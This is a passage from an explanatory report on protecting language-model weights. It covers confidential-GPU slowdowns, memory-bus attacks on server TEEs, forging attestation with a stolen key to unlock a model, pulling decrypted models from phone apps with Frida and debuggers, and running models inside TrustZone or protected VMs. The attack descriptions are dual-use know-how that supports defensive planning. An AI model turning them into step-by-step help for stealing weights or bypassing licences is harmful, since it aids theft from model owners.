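The stock settings are slow because the processor sends the GPU a separate command for each small step of the calculation. In confidential mode, each command took 15.7 microseconds to submit instead of 3.45. Asad and Grunseid's test program needed about 181 commands to produce one token for each request, and confidential mode increased the time for this from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. NVIDIA's software can instead record the whole sequence once as a "CUDA graph" and replay it with a single command. With CUDA graphs, confidential mode increased the time only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

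Encrypting traffic between GPUs is the other main source of slowdown. This is why eight GPUs lose more speed than four, and why training, in which the GPUs constantly exchange results, slows down even more. In the four-GPU test, the server reached 94% of its eight-GPU speed, so using fewer GPUs can save money and reduce the amount of traffic to encrypt. The low slowdown figures apply to workloads with long answers. When several GPUs process a long prompt and produce a short answer, encrypted traffic takes up a larger share of the total time. The hospital could therefore lose considerably more than 3% of its speed if it used a multi-GPU server to reduce long patient records to one-line summaries.

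Asad and Grunseid's commercial interest is a reason for caution about their best results. Their study left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the VM, and did not examine whether the protection works. NVIDIA, which has an even larger commercial interest, reports "minimal performance overheads" from its own Blackwell tests.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found much larger slowdowns in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The three work for Anonym, which Mozilla owns, and tested a rented Google Cloud server with one H100. Total output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second with Mistral-7B and from 994 to 820 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, losses of 15% and 17%. The paper reports the drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower result. Planners can use those percentages to work out how much extra confidential capacity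 would restore the original speed.

The average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%. These figures are less informative about normal use because the server was probably overloaded. Wang and colleagues sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, while in a separate test the same server completed at most 1.54. The average wait was 280 seconds even without confidential mode, if the units in the paper are right. Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time was spent, so it's unclear whether better settings would have brought the H100 closer to the B200. They advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity for a similar server and then testing it with the real workload, which is sensible advice for the hospital too.

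### Physical attacks on server TEEs

The hospital's administrators can also physically open the server. In late 2025, two groups of academic researchers published attacks that defeated the TEE using a device placed between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham produced Battering RAM. Georgia Tech and Purdue University produced WireTap and then, with the company Synkhronix, TEE.fail. Some of the attacks target Intel SGX, an older TEE that encloses a single program instead of a whole VM.

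| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Plaintext from SGX; a way to make an altered AMD VM pass attestation |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys, which they used to forge TDX reports |

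WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a compromise that manufacturers made for speed. AES-GCM requires a fresh nonce for every write, but a processor reads and writes memory so often that its memory encryption doesn't use one. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is therefore identical. An observer who sees enough of these repetitions during a cryptographic calculation can work out the secret key. Battering RAM instead interferes with which part of memory the processor reaches.

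TEE.fail matters most for the hospital's server, because confidential GPUs work with newer processors that use DDR5 memory. WireTap is relevant too, because Intel's program for signing TDX reports runs inside SGX. A thief who takes the signing key from SGX can forge a report for a confidential VM that doesn't exist.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to resist attacks of this kind. Nertney and Mandakolathur similarly exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from what NVIDIA's design covers. Yet they also list protection against basic physical attacks as a goal, which they describe as ensuring that devices inserted on buses "such as PCIe and DDR memory" can't leak data. Two months later, TEE.fail used such a device to extract data from DDR5 memory, with equipment that costs far less than the server. NVIDIA can't fix this weakness alone, because its design relies on the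 processor's manufacturer to protect main memory.

### Why a stolen attestation key defeats the broker

With a stolen attestation key, an attacker doesn't have to run the approved program. He asks the broker for a challenge and generates a transport key on an ordinary computer. He then writes a report that contains the approved digests, the fresh challenge and his own public key, and signs it with the stolen key. The certificate is genuine, the signature is valid, the challenge is new and the digests are on the list, so the broker encrypts the data key to his public key. He can then decrypt the 140 GB file wherever he likes. Help Net Security notes in its account of WCM that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorised or an attacker has already extracted it.

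Having the broker require a GPU report doesn't help much, because the attacker can attach a genuine GPU to his computer and have it sign an accurate report about itself. Confidential mode protects the GPU from software outside a confidential VM, but here the driver runs on a machine the attacker controls. He also receives the data key before any weights reach the GPU.

The attacker doesn't need access to the hospital's server if the broker accepts any genuine chip of the right type. He can buy a server, take it apart at home and extract its key. The company can prevent this by recording the identities of the hospital's chips at installation and accepting no others. The attacker then needs a key from one of the hospital's own machines, so the company is protected from outsiders but not from the hospital's staff.

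Location checks have a similar limit. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a reply reaches the broker within one millisecond of its request, the sender is at most 100 km away. The check shows that someone with the attestation key is near the broker, but that could be an administrator with a copy of the key on a laptop. A signed statement from the data centre's operator that a certain chip is in a certain rack is better evidence if the operator is independent, but in the example the operator is the party the company is worried about.

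Once someone discovers the theft, the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate, or the company can remove the chip from its own list. The broker then refuses further requests from that chip, but revocation can't recover a model that the attacker has already unlocked. Discovery may take a long time, because an attack that only monitors the memory leaves the server working normally. The manufacturer can also issue new attestation keys with a firmware update, but an attacker who still has the machine could extract those too.

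Physical custody prevents the attack, since someone has to open the server to carry it out. The company can keep the machine in a locked cage, use a case that erases the keys when opened, and require two people to be present during maintenance. A large cloud provider already controls access to its buildings, and customers usually can't touch the servers they rent. At the hospital, the people the company wants to keep out also control the building. The company would have to put its own lock on the rack and send its own technicians, or place the server in a third party's data centre. Using a third party would mean sending patient records out of the building, which the hospital wanted to avoid.

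## How well does encryption protect models inside phone apps?

Apps that encrypt their models usually decrypt them into ordinary memory, where the phone's owner can copy them with free software. By contrast, the hospital's staff would have to open the machine and attach equipment to its memory to get weights out of a working server TEE.

### What researchers recovered from real apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of this problem. The researchers downloaded 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. Their tool, ModelXRay, unpacked each app, searched its libraries for words such as "tensorflow" that suggest machine learning software, and picked out likely model files by name, folder and size. It then measured each file's entropy, the unpredictability of its bytes on a scale from 0 to 8. Unencrypted models mostly scored between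 3.5 and 7.5, while encrypted ones scored very close to 8. Compressed files also score high, so the tool excluded them by their format.

Of the 1,468 apps that contained models, 602 (41%) encrypted none of them, so anyone could steal the models by downloading and unzipping the app. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 were unencrypted, which is 65% (the paper prints 77%). One Chinese store supplied about three quarters of the apps with models, and 66% of those apps encrypted them. On Google Play only 47 of 178 (26%) did, so the overall figure overstates how many apps there encrypted their models.

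The researchers then attacked the encrypted models with a second tool, ModelXtractor, which runs an app on the attacker's own phone and uses Frida to monitor how the app handles memory. An app releases each block of memory when it no longer needs it. By then the app has normally decrypted the model, so ModelXtractor copies large blocks just before the app releases them. It identifies a model by finding words such as "conv1" and "relu", which name common parts of a neural network, or a block exactly as large as the encrypted file. If that fails, it can copy all of the app's working memory or intercept the functions that load and decrypt models.

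Sun and colleagues tried to recover models from 82 apps, allowing two hours for each. They could not get a suitable machine learning feature to run in 53 of them, often because the app required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the other 29, or 62% (the paper reports 66%). Several of the models came from companies that sell the same encrypted file to many app makers, so the 18 successes exposed models in 347 apps.

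Extra layers of encryption made little difference. One loan app encrypted each model and then the archive containing them, but the models still appeared in memory as plaintext. Another app encrypted both its model and the program that ran it. ModelXtractor's usual method failed on this app, but the researchers found the model in a copy of the app's working memory. The listed models were at most 20 MB, so a 2.3 GB model would take longer to copy.

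### Has protection improved since 2020?

The latest large count seems to be *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey) by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), who examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, searching the app packages worked for 49% of all models and 34% of distinct ones. More advanced attacks, which read memory or use indirect clues such as power consumption, often worked in the laboratory but failed on real apps. The samples and methods differ too much for a direct comparison with 2020, but nothing in these figures suggests that unprotected models had become rare.

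Newer work suggests that the better-protected apps have become harder to attack automatically. *THEMIS* (2025), which marks models so that their owners can recognise stolen copies, first had to extract encrypted models. In a pilot study on several real apps, the method from Sun and colleagues failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. *THEMIS* therefore traced which functions each app called while its model ran, and used this to locate the app's own decryption routine. The failures mainly show that a general-purpose tool can't anticipate every custom design, but an attacker who wants one valuable model can study that app by hand.

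Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in another survey with the short title *SoK*, also call theft from apps "far from trivial" because developers use custom encryption and software. But some models have little protection. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) recovered the model in SafetyCore, an Android service from Google that detects sensitive images, just by analysing stored files. According to the same paper, keeping the model off the disk wouldn't stop someone with privileged access to the phone. Most software that runs models is open source, so they can find the function that loads a model and use Frida to copy whatever the app passes to it.

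### A key held by the app

The simplest design leaves encryption to the app. Microsoft's *Use encrypted models with Windows ML* demonstrates this for Windows, and a phone app can do the same. The sample program generates a random 32-byte key, keeps it in a variable, and encrypts a small image-recognition model with AES. Before running the model, the program decrypts the whole file into memory, without writing the decrypted model to disk, and passes it to Windows ML, Microsoft's software for running models.

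Copying the sample exactly would not protect the model, because the program reads an unencrypted model from its installation folder and encrypts it only after starting. A real app would have to ship the encrypted file and obtain the key separately. An attacker can find a key stored in the app's code without running the app, or wait for the key to arrive if a server delivers it, as in the Cossack Labs scheme. The phone's hardware key storage can keep the key from leaving the chip, but it still decrypts data for the app, so an attacker who controls the app gets the decrypted data.

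The sample also uses an older form of AES, cipher-block chaining (CBC), which has no authentication tag. If someone changes one bit of the ciphertext, 16 bytes of the decrypted model are scrambled and one bit flips in the next 16, but the program usually reports no error unless the change affects the end of the file. The sample also uses too much memory for large models, because it holds the encrypted model, the decrypted model and a further copy for loading. For the company's phone model, these would take up 6.9 GB before inference begins. Encrypting the model in separate chunks with AES-GCM, as described for cloud storage, would let the program detect changes and use less memory. Microsoft warns that Windows ML provides no encryption service, so the developer is responsible for all of these choices.

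### Core ML encryption on iPhones

Apple takes the key out of the app's hands. Katti and Durant (2020), in *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*, presented the system at Apple's developer conference:

1. The developer asks Xcode, Apple's programming tool, for a key. Apple's cloud service generates it, stores it and sends a copy back to the developer.
2. Xcode compiles the model into the form that Core ML runs, then encrypts the compiled version. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* shows that this takes one extra setting, `--encrypt`, followed by the location of the key file.
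3. The encrypted model reaches the phone inside the app or as a separate download.
4. The first time the app loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it securely. This step needs a network connection, but later loads don't.
5. Core ML decrypts the model in memory, and the file on the phone stays encrypted.

This avoids the plaintext file that vixentael had to work around when the app did its own encryption with Core ML. The company also doesn't have to build a delivery scheme for iPhones, but it has to trust Apple, which generates the key and keeps a copy.

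Pastuszak (2026), working for the security company SecuRing, tried to break this protection in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*. He found that Xcode encrypts the model with AES-128, which uses a 128-bit key. This is shorter than the 256 bits in the European Code of Practice, but key length isn't the weak point, because an attacker testing a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Apple also adds 80 bytes of filler before encryption and rearranges the start of the file afterwards, but these steps would only slightly slow down someone who had the key.

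Pastuszak couldn't get the key. FairPlay, the system Apple uses to protect purchased media and apps, downloads the key and decrypts the model. Apple heavily obfuscates FairPlay's code to make it hard to follow. Pastuszak could see that a request for a key contains the key's identifier, the model's name and the developer's team number. He also saw hints of a way to request the raw key, but he couldn't work out how the phone builds these requests.

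Pastuszak then attached a debugger to the running app, traced the calls to Core ML and found where the app passes its input to the model. There he could supply his own input and get predictions from the model. He called the method "ugly", but it let him use someone else's encrypted model without decrypting it himself.

His article doesn't report an attempt to copy the decrypted weights from memory. Katti and Durant say the decrypted model exists there, so an attacker who could read that memory wouldn't need the key. The experiment is good evidence that Apple protects the key well, but it doesn't show that the weights are safe on a phone its owner fully controls.

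### Using a model without copying it

What Pastuszak did is less damaging than stealing the weights. Someone who did the same to the company's phone app could make its language model answer his own prompts, perhaps avoiding a subscription or a limit on use, and could connect the phone to another program that relies on the answers. But he would still need the phone and the app, the model would run only as fast as the phone allows, and an update might break his method. He couldn't move the model to a server, retrain it or publish it, as he could with a copy of the weights. At best, he could use the answers to train a surrogate model.

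Unauthorised use is also easier. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeMistify, a 2024 tool that finds the part of an app that runs its model and generates a script to operate that part. The script can supply new inputs and bypass licence checks. The tool worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%) because it can let the app load and decrypt the model.

For some companies, unlicensed use is the more immediate loss. Sun and colleagues reported that Face++, which sells face-recognition software, priced a licence that works offline on any number of devices at $50,000 to $200,000 a year. App makers often shipped the licence file unprotected inside the app. The researchers found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one shared by 12 companies. They considered this a likely sign of illegal use but didn't prove it. A licence that each device has to activate online lets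 the seller count devices, but it doesn't stop someone from misusing a model on an approved device.

### Samsung's wrapped models

Samsung tries to control use as well as copying. Its Knox system stores each model with a policy that names the apps allowed to run it, identified by package name, developer's signing key and minimum version. The keys stay in TrustZone, a TEE in Arm processors that separates a small "secure world" from Android. Samsung's tool wraps a model in several steps:

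1. It generates a random root key for the model.
2. From the root key it derives two others, one to encrypt the model and one to authenticate the policy.
3. It encrypts the model with AES-256-GCM, in numbered blocks if the model is large.
4. It computes an authentication code over the policy and the model's other details.
5. It encrypts the root key with a public key from Samsung, called the Model Origin Key, and packs everything into one file.

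Samsung's server sends the matching private key to the phone once, during setup, and only after the phone passes attestation. The server encrypts the key so that only a small program inside TrustZone can decrypt it. That program can use the key only if the phone has started with firmware that Samsung trusts. An attacker who adds their own app to the policy can't compute a matching authentication code, so the program refuses to decrypt the model.

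Pastuszak's approach would be harder here, though not impossible. An attacker who replaces the phone's firmware to gain full control loses access to the keys. If he instead modifies an approved app and installs it on a normal phone, he has to sign it with a different key, and the policy rejects it. He would need a software flaw that gave him control of the genuine app without altering the firmware. The policy wouldn't stop him in that case, because the requests would come from an approved app.

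A developer wraps a model once for many phones, which suggests that those phones all hold the same private key. If so, a flaw that exposed the key on one phone would let an attacker decrypt every model wrapped with the matching public key. The system also accepts only two TensorFlow formats and works only on Samsung Knox devices, so the company would have to convert its language model and use another method for users of other devices.

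| | Key held by the app | Core ML | Samsung Knox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the model's key | The developer | Apple | The developer, with Samsung's tool |
| Where the phone keeps the key | The app's code, memory or key storage | Storage managed by the operating system | TrustZone |
| Where plaintext weights appear | The app's memory | Memory, after Core ML decrypts them | Samsung doesn't specify |
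| What limits use of the model | Only the app's own checks | No published list of allowed apps | A policy that names the allowed apps |

Samsung says its service uses TrustZone and the phone's accelerators to load and run models securely, but doesn't say which memory holds the decrypted weights during inference. Keeping a key in TrustZone takes very little protected memory, while running a whole model there takes far more.

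### Making the app harder to attack

Developers often add protections around the encryption that make an app harder to study or alter, a practice known as hardening.

**Obfuscation** disguises the app's code or the model itself. ModelObfuscator, one of several research tools that Huang and colleagues compare, renames a model's parts, hides its parameters and adds unnecessary layers. It slowed the model by only about 1%, but increased memory use by about 20%. It was also vulnerable to tools such as Frida, so its developers built a successor, DynaMO, which alters the weights in one operation and corrects for the change in another. DynaMO cut the share of weights extracted by an attack from 99% to 53%, but used 28% more memory. If that overhead grew in proportion to size, the company's model would need about 650 MB more, which is a lot on a phone.

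Some developers turn the model into program code so that there is no separate model file to find, but this is also less secure than it looks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe REDLC, which uses machine learning to rebuild models from compiled programs. It recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy. Huang and colleagues point out that all obfuscation has a basic limit, because the disguised parts must still combine to give the original model's results. An attacker who only wants to use the model therefore doesn't need to understand the disguise.

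**App binding** makes a copied model useless outside its own app. MMGuard scrambles some of the weights and recovers them with a key derived partly from the app's signature. It also checks the model's digest at startup. In tests, it worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added 449 milliseconds to startup on average. However, the code that derives the key and compares the digests runs inside the app, where an attacker can study or change it.

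**Root detection** looks for signs that the phone's owner has taken full control of the operating system, such as altered system files, and blocks the model from loading if it finds any. **Anti-debugging checks** look for a debugger or a tool such as Frida attached to the app. The owner can defeat both by hiding what they look for or, as with certificate pinning, by changing the code that makes the decision. Adding more checks gives the owner more to find, but each can still be defeated in these ways.

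Hardening still has some value because it defeats attackers who depend on automated tools. THEMIS, a tool built by specialists, could mark the models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps, so roughly one in five resisted it. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to unfamiliar decryption functions and protections against repackaging. Hardening helps most when a thief wants many models and doesn't care which. The company in the example has one valuable model, so a skilled attacker may think it worth spending weeks on its app. An update with new checks forces him to start again only if he hasn't already copied the weights.

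**Monitoring downloads**, unlike the other measures, happens on the company's server, where the phone's owner can't switch it off. The company can block accounts that request the model unusually often, as in the anti-fraud system described earlier, but a thief needs only one ordinary download of a shared model.

The company's cheapest sensible choice is to use Apple's encryption on iPhones, keep the key in hardware storage on Android, and add moderate hardening. This stops people who only unpack apps. But the company should assume that a determined phone owner can use the model freely and may eventually copy it, so it shouldn't put weights in the app that it couldn't accept losing.

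### How much research concerns theft

Researchers who design defences have concentrated on theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025, of which 17 were on attacks, 44 were on defences and 10 were earlier surveys. Theft of the model or other intellectual property was the main subject of 27 defence papers (61%) and 4 attack papers (about a quarter). The share of defence papers is given as half in the review's abstract and around two thirds in its conclusion, but neither matches its counts exactly.

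The largest group of attack papers, 6 of 17, dealt with adversarial inputs, which are images or other data altered to make a model give a wrong answer. None of the 44 defence papers addressed them directly. The reviewers' search may have exaggerated this gap, because their search terms for defences included "model protection", "obfuscation" and "trusted execution", which all favour work on theft, but no term for making models resistant to adversarial inputs.

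Preventing theft can also make adversarial inputs harder to create. In one study that the review covers, researchers converted models from apps into a form that let them calculate how each change to an input would affect the output. Their altered inputs succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that relied only on submitting inputs and observing the outputs. Of the 1,468 apps that Sun and colleagues examined, 872 used a model to check that a real person was in front of the camera. Someone who steals such a model can test altered inputs on their own computer before trying them on a bank's app.

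## Can a whole language model run inside a phone's trusted execution environment?

Samsung's Knox system keeps a model's key in TrustZone, the TEE built into most phones with Arm processors. If the whole model also ran there, the phone's owner couldn't copy the weights from memory even with full control of Android. Researchers have run language models with up to 8 billion weights this way on development boards, but their designs change system software that normally only a phone's maker can replace.

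### How TrustZone divides a phone

TrustZone gives the processor two states, or "worlds". Android and its apps run in the normal world, while a small separate operating system runs a few trusted programs in the secure world. The processor switches between the worlds through the secure monitor, the most privileged firmware on the phone. The secure world can read all of the phone's memory, but the normal world can't read memory that belongs to the secure world.

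A hardware controller enforces this by checking each memory access. It can protect only about eight regions, each of which must be one unbroken range of physical addresses. Phone makers therefore usually set aside a small region when the phone starts, typically 10 to 32 MB (Moon, Kim and colleagues, *ASGARD*, 2025). That is enough for a program that manages keys, but the company's model needs 2.3 GB.

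The secure world also can't normally use the neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip designed for the arithmetic in neural networks. Phone makers assign it to the normal world, where ordinary apps use it for tasks such as improving photos. Moving it to the secure world is difficult because its driver, the software that operates it, relies on much of Linux. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *TZ-LLM* that the driver for their test board and the Linux code it needs total over 60,000 lines, compared with 17,000 for their entire secure operating system. A flaw in the added code could expose the secure world's secrets.

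*Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020), an early system, avoided the secure world's small memory by temporarily reserving one processor core and using TrustZone's memory controller to lock a block of ordinary memory to it. The program inside had to pass attestation before the model's owner sent the key, and the owner could withhold the key once a licence expired. The test model recognised spoken words and took 387 milliseconds to process 100 seconds of recordings, compared with 379 without protection. But it was only 49 KB, about 47,000 times smaller than the company's model, and it didn't need an NPU. Bayerl and colleagues used a development board because most phone makers restrict developers' access to TrustZone.

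### Why a protected language model starts slowly

TZ-LLM runs an entire language model in the secure world. The main example is Llama-3-8B, which takes up about 8 GB when each weight is stored in 8 bits. Permanently reserving that much secure memory on a phone would leave too little for Android. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *FlexServe* that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory was already using 8.83 GB just after starting.

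The alternative is to borrow memory from Android for each request and return it afterwards. Wang and colleagues first measured a simple version of this, which completes each step before starting the next:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Set up the software and the tokenizer | 2.3 s |
| Obtain 8 GB of unbroken memory | Up to 4.2 s |
| Read the encrypted weights from storage | About 4.2 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s |
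| **Total before computation starts** | **11.6 s** |
| Process a 512-token prompt on the main processor | 164 s |

The storage time is the total minus the time for the other steps, and it fits the board's read speed of about 2 GB per second. Decryption is the shortest step. Obtaining the memory takes longer because Android gives programs memory in scattered 4 KB pages. To clear one unbroken range, Linux has to copy other programs' pages elsewhere and record their new locations.

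The user would wait almost three minutes for the first token, mostly because the main processor takes 164 seconds to process the whole prompt. The NPU made that step 12.5 times faster in the tests, which would reduce it to about 13 seconds. The 11.6-second start would then be nearly half of the wait, so TZ-LLM has to speed up both steps.

### Loading weights in the order of use

A language model runs its layers in a fixed order, so the software knows which weights it will need next. TZ-LLM uses this to overlap the steps. While the NPU computes one layer, the main processor can decrypt the weights for the next and the storage can deliver those for the layer after that. Wang and colleagues call this pipelined restoration. For each group of weights, it works as follows:

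1. The secure world asks Linux for memory directly after the block it already holds, and checks that the new memory is in the right place.
2. Linux reads the encrypted weights from storage into that memory, which is still unprotected.
3. The secure world extends its protected region to cover the new memory.
4. It decrypts the weights there and uses them for the computation.

Linux handles only ciphertext. The model's key is also stored encrypted, under a key protected by the phone's hardware, and the secure operating system releases the model's key only to the program that runs the model.

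The main processor clears memory, decrypts weights and does some of the model's arithmetic. TZ-LLM gives priority to arithmetic that is ready to run, then to preparing the weights needed soonest. It also splits the preparation into small pieces so that it can interrupt this work. Under heavy memory use, the resulting delay was at most 9.9% above the theoretical minimum for any schedule.

After answering a request, TZ-LLM can keep some weights in secure memory for the next one. It returns memory to Android starting with the last layers, which keeps the protected region in one piece and leaves the first layers ready to use. It also saves a copy of the software's initial state to avoid repeating the 2.3-second setup.

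This method is less efficient for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. TZ-LLM can't predict which ones the model will use, so it loads them all.

### Sharing the neural processor

If Linux and the secure world each had a complete NPU driver, switching the NPU between them would be slow because the driver taking over would have to restart. On the test board, restarting took 32 milliseconds per switch. TZ-LLM keeps the full driver in Linux and adds a driver of about 1,000 lines to the secure world. This smaller driver only starts protected jobs and handles their completion.

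For each protected job, the small driver places an empty "shadow" job in Linux's normal queue. When the shadow job's turn comes, Linux hands over the NPU. The small driver first blocks the normal world from controlling the NPU, then waits for any unfinished job to end, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. If it allowed access first, a job Linux had started earlier could copy the weights out.

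Linux still schedules the jobs, so an attacker who controls it could try to repeat a protected job or run jobs in the wrong order. To prevent this, the small driver numbers the jobs and checks each one before starting it. Linux can still delay or block jobs, which stops the model from working but doesn't reveal its weights.

### What the tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small development board with a Rockchip RK3588 chip and 16 GB of memory. The board ran OpenHarmony, an open-source mobile operating system, and used llama.cpp to run the models. The four models, all stored at 8 bits per weight, were TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-3.8B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers filled much of the remaining memory with other work to make unbroken ranges of memory harder to obtain. The results in the table come from three collections of realistic tasks: holding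 conversations, summarizing chats and controlling apps.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The simple TrustZone version | 76.1 to 90.9% shorter | 0.9 to 23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model reloaded for each request | 5.2 to 28.3% longer | 1.3 to 4.9% slower |
| An unprotected model kept in memory | 8.1 to 21.2% longer on two collections; roughly 2.5 to 3.7 times as long on conversations | 1.3 to 4.9% slower |

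The reduction of "up to 90.9%" highlighted in the paper's abstract is relative to a weak baseline, a simple version that uses no NPU and does everything in sequence. The NPU alone accounted for a reduction of up to 87.2%. Cutting a 176-second wait by 90.9% would still leave 16 seconds.

The second row is the best measure of the delay that protection adds, because the unprotected system also uses the NPU and overlaps its steps. The delay can exceed the averages, though. With 128-token prompts, it ranged from 22.2 to 55.3%. With shorter prompts, the system has to wait for storage anyway, and with longer ones, the NPU stays busy, so TZ-LLM can decrypt weights and clear memory in the meantime. With medium-length prompts, the main processor becomes the bottleneck and less of this work can overlap with other steps.

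Wang and colleagues call keeping the model in memory impractical. That is reasonable for an 8 GB model but less convincing for the example model, which would need only about 1.2 GB at 8 bits per weight. Many phones could keep that in memory, so the company should also consider the option in the third row. TZ-LLM can narrow the gap by keeping weights in secure memory, as long as Android doesn't need the space.

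Other apps also slowed down, with scores on Geekbench, a standard speed test, falling by up to 6.7% while TZ-LLM repeatedly obtained memory and processed prompts. The slowdown is temporary because TZ-LLM doesn't move memory while it generates the rest of an answer.

### What TZ-LLM assumes

TZ-LLM is designed to resist an attacker who controls Android or Linux, including the phone's owner. Its security depends on the secure monitor, the secure operating system, the small NPU driver and the program that runs the model. The phone checks at startup that this software is genuine, but the check doesn't find flaws in it. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that such flaws have led to serious attacks on TrustZone.

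Wang and colleagues exclude side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. TZ-LLM's design creates two, because it exposes to Linux how much memory each group of weights needs and how long each NPU job takes. These may reveal the model's architecture but not the values of its weights.

They also exclude physical attacks on memory, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt it. In a cold-boot attack, an attacker cools the memory chips so that they briefly keep their contents without power, then reads them. This takes skill, but the phone's owner has the device and plenty of time. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe GuardiaNN, a separate research system designed to resist such attacks on TrustZone devices.

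As with Core ML, the phone's owner may still be able to use the model without copying it, because the app that sends the prompts runs in the normal world.

The company's main obstacle is installation. TZ-LLM required changes to only about 110 lines of the secure operating system and 364 lines of Linux, but an app can't change either. The company would need an agreement with each phone maker and a different small driver for each type of NPU. Wang and colleagues examined Qualcomm's open-source driver and concluded that they could extract a small driver from it, but they built only the Rockchip version.

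### Protecting separate pages of memory

FlexServe, from the same institute in Shanghai, can keep a model in pages scattered across memory instead of one unbroken block. It uses the processor's support for virtual machines, which adds a second set of tables that determine which physical pages an operating system can reach. A small monitor protects the model's pages by removing them from the tables that Linux uses. Obtaining 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for an unbroken block on the same board.

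Wang and colleagues considered this approach and rejected it. The extra tables slow every program in the normal world for as long as the protection is on, by 2.0% on average and up to 9.8% in their tests. The tables also don't stop other devices from reading memory directly, so the monitor has to supervise those devices' access too.

Wu and colleagues added that supervision, and their system switches the protection off when nobody has used the model for a while. The slowdown then disappears, but weights left in those pages would be readable, so the system has to erase them before switching the protection off and reload them later. Frequent users would therefore still experience the small slowdown, while occasional users would often wait for the model to load.

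Without stored weights, FlexServe produced the first token 1.85 times as fast on average as a TrustZone design that used the NPU and overlapped its steps. That design resembles TZ-LLM, but Wu and colleagues didn't test TZ-LLM itself. FlexServe produced later tokens 0.57 to 6.29% more slowly than without protection. It doesn't claim to protect against physical attacks or side channels, and the phone's maker has to sign it.

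### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm designed its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) to remove several of TrustZone's limits. It adds a "realm" world for protected virtual machines, like the confidential VMs on servers. The hardware controls access to memory in small pieces, so a realm can grow without needing one continuous block. Neither Android nor the secure world can read a realm's memory, so a flaw in one of the phone maker's secure programs wouldn't by itself expose the model. A realm also supports attestation, so the company could send its model only to an approved program, much as it does with the hospital's server.

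Abdollahi and colleagues built a prototype with eight models, the largest being TinyLlama-1.1B, which is close in size to the company's model. Running a model in a realm took 17 to 23% more processor instructions than running it in an ordinary virtual machine (the paper gives the maximum as 22%). The researchers warn that this doesn't predict the slowdown on a phone, because they used Arm's simulator, which counts instructions accurately but doesn't time them reliably. The realm also had no access to an NPU or graphics processor, though Arm planned to add that access later.

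In tests on two small image models, hiding the weights in a realm also made it harder for an attacker to work out whether particular images had been in a model's training data. The attacker's success rate fell by an average of 8.3 percentage points. The tests didn't include a language model.

No hardware with CCA existed when Abdollahi and colleagues did this work. A year later, in April 2026, Wang and colleagues still described hardware for confidential virtual machines as unavailable on mobile devices, so the company can't base a 2026 app on CCA.

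### Protected virtual machines on Android

Android's protected virtual machines already work on some phones. Google's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* defines them as virtual machines whose memory stays isolated even if an attacker takes over the main Android system. On Google's phones, a small hypervisor called pKVM enforces this isolation with the same kind of tables that FlexServe uses. Qualcomm offers a hypervisor called Gunyah for the same purpose. Under Google's definition, a protected virtual machine can also run in CCA's realm world.

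Support for the Android Virtualization Framework varies between phones. Google's *Getting started with Android Virtualization Framework* lists the Pixel 6 and 7, the Pixel Fold and the Pixel Tablet, although the feature is off by default on the Pixel 6. In early 2025, Android Authority reported that many Android devices supported the framework but no Samsung device did, and that Google was starting to require support in new chipsets. Phones with newer chips are therefore more likely to have it in 2026, but the company distributing the model can't assume that every customer's phone does.

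Moon and colleagues started from the standard version of pKVM, which leaves the NPU under Android's control. Their system, ASGARD, can lend the NPU to a protected virtual machine, and resets it before returning it so that no part of the model remains inside. This required changes to the hypervisor, so the company would again need the phone maker's help.

Moon and colleagues tested ASGARD on a commercial Android board with six small image-recognition and text-processing models. Some operations don't run on the NPU, and the system had to leave the protected virtual machine briefly each time work passed back to the main processor. One text model required 38 of these exits and ran 33.88% slower than without protection. Grouping these operations together reduced the exits to 20 and the slowdown to 3.26%. With grouping, the six models ran between 1.36% faster and 6.07% slower than their unprotected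 versions.

These results don't show how a large language model would perform. Each virtual machine had 512 MB of memory, less than half of what the company's model needs even at 8 bits per weight. ASGARD's security also depends on trusting the secure world, which can read a protected virtual machine's memory on these chips. ASGARD doesn't defend against physical attacks.

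## Can an ordinary processor do most of the work without learning the weights?

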